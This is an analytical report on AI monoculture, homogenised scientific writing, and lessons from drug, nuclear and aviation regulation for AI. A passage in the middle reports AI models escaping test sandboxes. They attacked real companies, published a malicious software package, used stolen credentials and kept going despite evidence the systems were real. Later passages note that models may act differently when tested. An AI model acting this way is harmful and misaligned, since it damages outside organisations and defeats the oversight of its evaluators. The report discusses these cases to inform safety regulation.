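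They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But random ranking is an odd baseline for a labour market, because the employers were all filling the same job and some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to it.

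Comparing models in pairs can also conceal how often all of them fail together. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

| Question | Who fails in case 1 | Who fails in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model fails on two questions, and each pair of models shares exactly one failure. But a user who consulted all three models would get no correct answer to a quarter of the questions in case 1, and would get at least one correct answer to every question in case 2.

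Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models had implied a rate of 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the predicted rate.

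Jo, Garg and Raghavan object that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. This is criticism from inside the field, since Garg worked on both papers and Raghavan helped develop the theory that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions. They borrowed a formula from exam design:

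P(model j gets question i right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Accounting for how easy each question is removed most of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some models.

However, nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model. The formula estimates difficulty from how many models get the question wrong, so it can't distinguish a blind spot that every model shares from a hard question. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone but were visibly similar when other companies' models were added.

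The right comparison depends on what people would use otherwise. If every model misses a tumour that a doctor would have spotted, replacing the doctor with a model harms the patient, whether statisticians attribute the miss to a hard scan or to similarity between the models. If doctors would have missed it too, the replacement loses nothing in that case. Benchmarks that test only models can't distinguish between these two situations.

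In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation, r, of 0.77. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters multiplies the variance of their error by (1 + 2r)/3. At r = 0.77, averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with two-thirds if the errors were independent.

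Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Spiro then checked whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Students or small investors might have more reason to do so.

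### More uniform writing and research

Doshi and Hauser found in an experiment that ideas from GPT-4 made stories more alike. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in published science, where the evidence is extensive but indirect.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in AI, statistics, biology and medicine. They fitted a trend to the months before ChatGPT's release and measured how it changed afterwards. In all four fields, average word length grew faster after the release than before it. The most complex sentence in each abstract became grammatically simpler, and the sentences within an abstract became more alike in structure. Some changes were brief. Use of "delve", a word that people associate with ChatGPT, rose sharply and then fell.

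These results measure variety within each abstract, not between authors. Hubarava and Ineichen also rightly decline to attribute individual changes to AI. Every field gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so the study had no comparison group like the colleges still waiting for Facebook, and it could not separate ChatGPT's effects from those of anything else that changed scientific writing after 2022.

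*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release with 3,000 human passages that a language model had "improved". The papers had changed in broadly the same ways as the rewritten passages, which used a narrower range of words, so AI is a likely cause of many of the changes. In a small pilot study, readers found the rewritten passages clearer and more exciting, so each author may have had good reason to use a model.

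*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of scientists' native languages in their abstracts have become fainter since language models arrived. When the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract, the traces faded much further. They treat this as an upper bound, because real authors use different tools and many use none. It is debatable whether the fading is a loss, since scientists whose papers reviewers used to mark down for awkward English may be glad to sound like other authors.

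A narrower range of research topics would be more worrying than a narrower range of words. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of papers that didn't, apparently because AI-assisted research concentrates on areas with plentiful data.

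The 4.63% is the difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, mostly older forms of machine learning. Scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may also find AI most useful, in which case the crowding came before the use of AI.

AI can also spread research across more subjects. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no similar shift in early drug development so far. AlphaFold supplied missing data on neglected proteins, so its effect is consistent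 with the idea that scientists choose subjects for which data is available. A tool that only analyses existing data may have the opposite effect.

### Harm before any sale

A model can also harm outsiders before it is released. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that one of these models was an internal research model not intended for general release.

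The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious program with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, a public software registry. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. The research model scanned about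 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded it was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The organisations were harmed because their computers were on the internet, whether or not they had ever bought or used Claude. A rule based on sales or monthly users doesn't protect against this, so the difficulty of classifying the laboratory model, discussed earlier, is a practical problem. But the damage was acute and fell on a few organisations, so it isn't evidence of slow harm to a population. Anthropic believes none of it would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, and ordinary laboratory precautions might prevent most such accidents.

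Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 attack with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

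The audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included an exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so it is uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

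The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. They learned of them because Anthropic had kept records, searched them and chosen to tell the organisations. Its first search missed the fourth incident, which emerged while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no others that were as serious. It has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for METR's own investigation. Anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users would need similar access to ChatGPT's conversations, which are far more private than test logs.

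## The regulatory record of medicines and nuclear power

Anthropic decided for itself how far to search its test records and whom to tell about the break-ins. Drug companies and reactor operators have less freedom. US law requires drug makers to report serious side effects to the government, and federal inspectors work full time at every nuclear power plant. Both industries also need a regulator's permission before selling a drug or starting a reactor. Several proposals for AI copy one of these regimes, but lawmakers designed each regime to prevent particular kinds of harm.

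### Two disasters and two drug laws

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's appearance, smell and taste, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, as Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe*. The law didn't require a safety test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

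Congress then passed the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the agency didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was insufficient and refused to approve it, although the company pressured her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide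 (1950-2000)*.

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market, but Merrell had given it to about 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and nearly 20,000 patients took it as part of a loosely run trial. The law governed sales, and this distribution didn't count as a sale. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American births affected by the drug.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 gave the FDA closer control over trials and required researchers, with some exceptions, to get patients' informed consent. Companies now had to wait for the agency's decision, however long it took. They also had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was effective as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and advertising since 1959, and the thalidomide disaster helped a much broader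 law to pass.

Under the new requirement, the FDA had experts review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and it eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. Patients had been taking these drugs without benefit, accepting side effects and sometimes forgoing a better treatment.

### What a drug trial can miss

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then tells the FDA how it plans to test the drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to block the plan. In Phase 1 trials, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people to look for a safe dose. In Phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. FDA reviewers then decide whether the benefits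 outweigh the risks for a stated use.

The maker carries the burden of proof throughout, so if the evidence is unclear, the company can't sell.

Even a good trial leaves a lot of room for rare harms. If nobody among n patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about

3 / n

Even if a trial of 3,000 people finds no harm, the drug could still harm up to 1 in 1,000 people who take it. If 10 million people then take the drug, it could harm as many as 10,000.

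The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approval. Manufacturers must pass on reports of serious side effects, and doctors and patients can submit their own. These reports work best when the harm is unusual. The limb defects caused by thalidomide were normally so rare that a cluster stood out. A drug that makes a common disease more common is much harder to detect, because each case looks like one that would have happened anyway.

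The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials before approval, and the results showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. In 2000, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis found heart attacks in 0.4% of those on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a warning in the label.

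Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial meant to show that the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen roughly one extra case every three years. Across a million patient-years, the same difference comes to 7,200 extra cases. Graham and colleagues (2005) used the records of 1.4 million members of a California health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

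Two trials with a few thousand patients each detected the harm from Vioxx, although people often cite it as a harm that only mass use could reveal. Mass use did make the damage enormous. The approval trials did not run long enough or include enough patients at high enough risk. The FDA was also weak after approval, since it had to negotiate over the label while sales continued. In 2007 Congress let it order label changes and further studies, and told it to build a system for searching the health records of millions of patients.

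### When the patient benefits and others pay

Trials could in principle measure the harm from Vioxx because it affected the people who took the drug, whereas antibiotic resistance also harms people who never took the antibiotics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2019 that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year.

Antibiotic resistance grows with total use, which drug approval does not limit. Since 2003 the FDA has required antibiotic labels to carry an instruction to prescribe the drugs only for proven or strongly suspected bacterial infections, but doctors don't have to follow it.

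Limiting the use of a new antibiotic also limits what its maker can earn. The FDA approved a new antibiotic from the American company Achaogen in June 2018. Hospitals sensibly kept such drugs in reserve, sales were poor, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy the following April. The drug was safe, effective and legal to sell, so approval alone couldn't have solved this problem. Britain has since begun paying makers of some antibiotics an annual fee that doesn't depend on how much doctors use the drugs.

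A regulator can act on population effects if the law allows it. The FDA approved the antibiotic enrofloxacin for chickens in the 1990s. It later concluded that the drug was producing resistant *Campylobacter*, a cause of food poisoning, and that people were catching it from poultry. Because of this risk to people, rather than any harm to the chickens, the agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2000. It succeeded in 2005, after five years of legal dispute during which farmers could go on using the drug.

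### Licensing a reactor

Nuclear regulators can't use controlled trials to measure the risk of a meltdown, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge a reactor mainly from its design, the past performance of its parts and calculations about what could go wrong.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors by two routes. Under the older one, a company needs a construction permit before it builds and an operating licence before it starts the reactor. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a single licence covering both, using a design the NRC has already certified. In either case the company describes the plant, the site, its emergency plans and how the reactor would behave in a long list of accidents. NRC staff check the analysis, an independent committee of experts reviews it, and local opponents can ask for a hearing. An operating licence lasts up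 to 40 years and the NRC can renew it.

The commission also supervises how people run nuclear plants. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Nothing was wrong with the reactors, so testing the hardware would not have given the commission a reason to act.

To estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. The yearly chance of a large release by this route is

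10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. Adding up all the routes gives the total.

Multiplying the failure rates works only if the failures are independent. If each of two backup generators fails once in 100 attempts, both should fail together once in 10,000. But if a flood disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together about once in 900. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at once. For the same reason, a shared lending model is worse than three independent ones.

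The method has had a mixed record. A large government study introduced it in 1975 and concluded that reactor accidents were far less likely to kill people than many everyday hazards. Reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes. The study's overall risk estimates deserved little trust, but it had usefully ranked small leaks and human error as greater dangers than the giant pipe break that engineers mostly worried about.

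### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC published safety goals that put numbers on acceptable risk. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000, and of dying from cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the limits work out at

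0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death

0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer

per person per year. These are goals for writing rules, not limits that a neighbour can enforce in court. Because it is difficult to calculate deaths, the NRC also uses a simpler target: serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

That target applies to one reactor. The United States has about 94, and if each only just met it, the chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years would be

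1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)^(94 × 40) ≈ 31%

Most American plants have estimated risks well below the target, so the real chance of core damage should be lower than the target implies. But a target for each reactor doesn't limit the total risk as the fleet grows. The worldwide record is also worse than the target. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, though a single tsunami caused three of the five.

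Using deaths as the measure also leaves out a lot. Radiation from Fukushima killed almost nobody, and the Japanese government has attributed one death to it. But more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,000 deaths. A reactor could meet both of the NRC's health goals and still leave a region empty for years.

### Who pays, and who inspects

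Drug makers can face very large damages. Merck, for example, agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, limits the nuclear industry's liability. Congress passed it in 1957 because insurers wouldn't cover a major nuclear accident and companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance.

Under the current version, each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large US reactor must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about anything beyond that. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time, so the public would have to pay for most of an accident that size.

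The liability cap is a subsidy that weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The shared payment partly makes up for this, because it gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After Three Mile Island, the companies set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of near misses.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, uses seals, cameras and visits to check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. It has no comparable power over safety. Under a separate treaty, countries review each other's safety reports. The agency can't close an unsafe reactor, and its experts inspect a plant's operations only when the country's government invites them.

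### What caution costs

Requiring approval can also kill people by delaying or blocking something useful. These victims are hard to identify because nobody knows which patients a delayed or blocked drug would have saved.

Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But if a third of the earlier drugs didn't work, part of that fall was no loss. The number also fell in Britain, though by less, and Britain hadn't passed the same law.

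Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress sped up FDA reviews by letting the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. If they are right, the extra time spent on the older reviews had been doing more harm than good. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although FDA researchers disputed their data. Another danger of the fees is that an agency's funding can make it beholden to the companies it regulates, as experts convened by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned in *FDA for AI* (2024).

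FDA review is now a small part of the time a new drug takes to reach the market, which the agency put at more than ten years in one of its podcasts. A standard review takes about a year. In another podcast, FDA officials looked forward to cutting some reviews to one or two months, but even that would shorten the total by less than a tenth. Most of the remaining time goes to research and trials, some of which a careful company would do even if they weren't required.

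Reactors have become much more expensive than drugs. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and started about seven years late. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its design for certification. Regulation is only part of the explanation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused most of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987, with safety rules as one cause among several. South Korea also regulates its reactors, yet its costs fell as it built the same designs repeatedly. NuScale had a certified design but still cancelled its first project in 2023, when the expected price of the electricity rose.

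Making reactors expensive can harm public health if utilities burn coal instead. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009. The NRC's safety goals compare the risk a plant poses to its neighbours with the other risks they face, but when the NRC refuses or delays a licence, it doesn't count the harm to people who breathe smoke from the fuel burned instead.

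Complaints like these led to a sharp change in policy. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and to finish an overhaul of its rules by November 2026. A companion order set a goal of starting three test reactors by July 2026 under the Energy Department's authority, outside the usual NRC process. Fixed deadlines could remove much waste, but they could also repeat the problem that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn thought they had found at the FDA. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that it will take many years of operation to find out.

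| | Medicines | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mainly patients; with antibiotics, other people too | Workers, neighbours and sometimes a whole region |
| What the regulator examines | Trials of the drug in people, for a stated use | The design, the site, the operator and calculated accidents |
| Who must prove what | The maker, that benefits outweigh risks for that use | The applicant, that the plant adequately protects the public |
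| Who can stop use | The FDA or the maker; each patient can also refuse | The NRC or the operator; neighbours can only move away |
| Whether harm is reversible | Patients can stop taking a drug, but deaths, birth defects and resistance remain | Operators can shut a reactor, but contamination can last for decades |

Nuclear power is a closer match than medicines for a technology that affects people who never chose it. Each new reactor also needs its own licence, whereas a drug company can go from a thousand patients to ten million without further permission, as long as the approved use stays the same.

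### An FDA for AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, wants AI companies to prove to a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) calls this an "FDA-style approval system". According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Hinton said in a podcast broadcast on 6 October 2026 that a drug maker has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least such a requirement. Hinton guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a private briefing for US senators, and that Hinton doesn't want AI development to stop.

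That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own safety tests. This was better than releasing it, and it shows that testing before release can change a decision. But under the present arrangement, OpenAI wrote the tests and chose the pass mark, and no law would have stopped it from lowering the mark.

Hinton's figure of a billion dollars is a fair estimate for a drug, including the cost of the drugs that fail, but it would be a strange target for AI. Drug makers recover the money because patents and other legal protections keep competitors away for years, while an AI company's rivals may release something similar within months. A fixed cost of that size would mostly protect the companies that can already afford it from competition.

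Salvador offers a more detailed plan in *Certified Safe*, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Any model whose training would exceed a threshold of computation would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts its capabilities and agrees to security measures. The regulator then authorises training.
2. During training, the regulator monitors progress. The two sides write a list of requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one.
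3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card setting out how the developer may deploy it and what monitoring must follow.

The plan's greatest strength is that it starts before training, so it would have covered the unreleased research model that broke into an outside company's systems in 2026. A rule about sales would not have covered that model, much as the 1938 drug law did not cover Merrell's "trial". Salvador still lists unapproved internal use as one of five main obstacles. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, finding experiments that reliably test them, the crudeness of a computation threshold, and the burden on American companies.

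Salvador calls the FAA process remarkably successful because US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing. That record ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. More importantly, the US figure excluded two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate checks to developers, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

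Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful about approval regulation for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell identify several ways in which AI fits it badly. The product is hard to define when a developer keeps updating a model and other companies build on it. Many possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their probability. Risks can spread from one system or user to others, whereas a pill acts on the patient who takes it. Responsibility is divided among those who train, adapt and deploy a model. Carpenter and Ezell leave approval open for later, but think governments should first learn from lighter rules and improve the tests.

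Antibiotics weaken Carpenter and Ezell's contrast a little, because drug regulators have for 80 years had to deal with resistance, a risk that spreads. But regulators have handled it badly, so the example supports Carpenter and Ezell's caution more than it supports copying the FDA.

Other critics object to the idea itself. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer's point that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" for the digital revolution and needs no AI department now. That history shows that a country can get a useful technology without such an agency, but it doesn't show that the country avoided the harms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's "try-first" policy, which treats AI mainly as an opportunity. The best version of this objection resembles the one about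 delayed drugs, since a model held back for a year can't be used to find a cure or a security flaw in that year. Supporters reply that voluntary promises have already failed. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

The AI Now Institute's experts thought that FDA-style documentation alone would be a large improvement, because companies that keep records notice more themselves and leave evidence for later enforcement. The organisations that Claude models broke into learned of the break-ins only through such records.

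### What is a general-purpose model for?

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. That use determines whom researchers recruit, what they measure and which risks are worth taking. A drug that causes hair loss may be acceptable for treating cancer but not headaches.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. People ask the same chatbot to write code, explain a rash and help them through a divorce. A developer can't test every use, and averaging results across uses would hide the dangerous ones. The FDA also asks whether a product works, and it is unclear what that would mean for a general-purpose model. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy, and that regulators need to judge the two together. Doing so is easy for a hospital's sepsis detector but very hard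 for a chatbot.

The FDA has already authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI with a narrow purpose. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program for finding tumours in scans, but may not need it to offer a chatbot that will also look at scans, as long as the company never advertises this use.

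One answer is to approve uses instead of models. Saparning (2026) proposes in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that a regulator should score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and how easily outsiders can audit it. A hospital's system for sorting emergency patients would need its own certificate, even if the same model already had one for a warehouse. The deployment would go ahead only if every score reached a threshold:

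min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

The rule stops a developer from making up for poor control with high scores elsewhere. As written, though, it would let a more dangerous deployment pass more easily, because R measures the expected harm and E the size of the effects on outsiders. Saparning presumably intends high scores to be good. A deeper problem is that the effects on outsiders may be small for each deployment but large in total. If a thousand employers each got a certificate for software that replaces two beginners, there would be 2,000 fewer jobs for beginners, and nobody would have decided whether that was acceptable.

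Approving specific uses also does little to control how people use a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. Drugs pose the same difficulty, since American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, and do so in roughly a fifth of prescriptions. But a doctor still has to prescribe the drug, whereas people can use ChatGPT without going through a professional.

A regulator could instead test for things that a model must not do in any use, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking out of its test environment. These tests don't require an intended use, and they are closer to how the NRC treats a reactor. They suit acute harms much better than slow ones, because nobody can write a pass-or-fail test for a harm like making school essays pointless.

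### Running a laboratory like a reactor

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and called for AI companies to learn from nuclear plants. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI grows more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security around its research, working more with outside testers and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

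Robinson wants several layers of safeguards to keep any one human mistake from becoming a catastrophe, since people will sometimes make mistakes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. This is mostly a way of working, and a company could start on it immediately without a new law. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj also looks to the nuclear industry for lessons.

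Reactor designers assume that any single safeguard may fail. The 2026 break-ins support that assumption, since one misunderstanding about internet access was enough to let Anthropic's models out. Layers of safeguards help only if they fail independently. If a company uses one model to watch another and both have the same blind spot, both can miss the same problem, just as one flood can disable two generators in the same basement.

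The rest of the nuclear regime applies less well to AI. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The specialised chips used for training are easier to count, which is why Salvador wants more research into tracking them. Congress capped liability when companies would not build reactors without a cap. AI companies have been building without one, so a cap would protect them in return for very little. The shared insurance payment is more attractive, because it would give each laboratory a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

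The NRC based its 1986 safety goals on the other risks that people already face, rather than on a record of meltdowns. It decided that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to those risks. A government could set a safety goal for AI in the same way, even though nobody has data on how often AI causes a catastrophe. For instance, it could decide that AI systems should add no more than 0.1% to the yearly risk of dying in an accident.

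Data matters for checking whether a product meets the goal. Reactor engineers have seen few meltdowns, but they have watched thousands of pumps and valves for decades and know how the parts connect. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model or knows how often each one fails. A company can also replace a model within weeks, so last year's failure rates may be of little use in judging this year's product.

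AI does have one advantage, which is that tests are quick. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A computer can run those in a day, whereas a nuclear engineer would need 30,000 years of reactor operation. Numerical goals are therefore practical now for common, recognisable failures such as flattery or bad medical advice.

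Test results are much less reliable for rare and severe failures, because they predict those failures only if the trials resemble real use. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, whereas a pump fails at the same rate whether or not an engineer is watching. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 would behave, and repeating them wouldn't have helped. Until developers can show that their tests predict behaviour outside the laboratory, a claim that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster would deserve about as much trust as the totals in the 1975 reactor study.

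## Infrastructure failures and the rules that followed

Estimates of how often a complex system will fail can be badly wrong, so regulators of power grids and banks also assume that something will fail and check whether the rest of the system could keep working. They adopted or tightened this approach after failures that hurt millions of people who had never dealt with the company where the trouble began.

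### The 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a high-voltage power line in northern Ohio touched a tree and switched off. Its owner, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and two more main lines failed for the same reason within 36 minutes. The company's operators didn't realise how serious this was, because their alarm software had stopped working almost an hour before the first line failed and nobody had told them.

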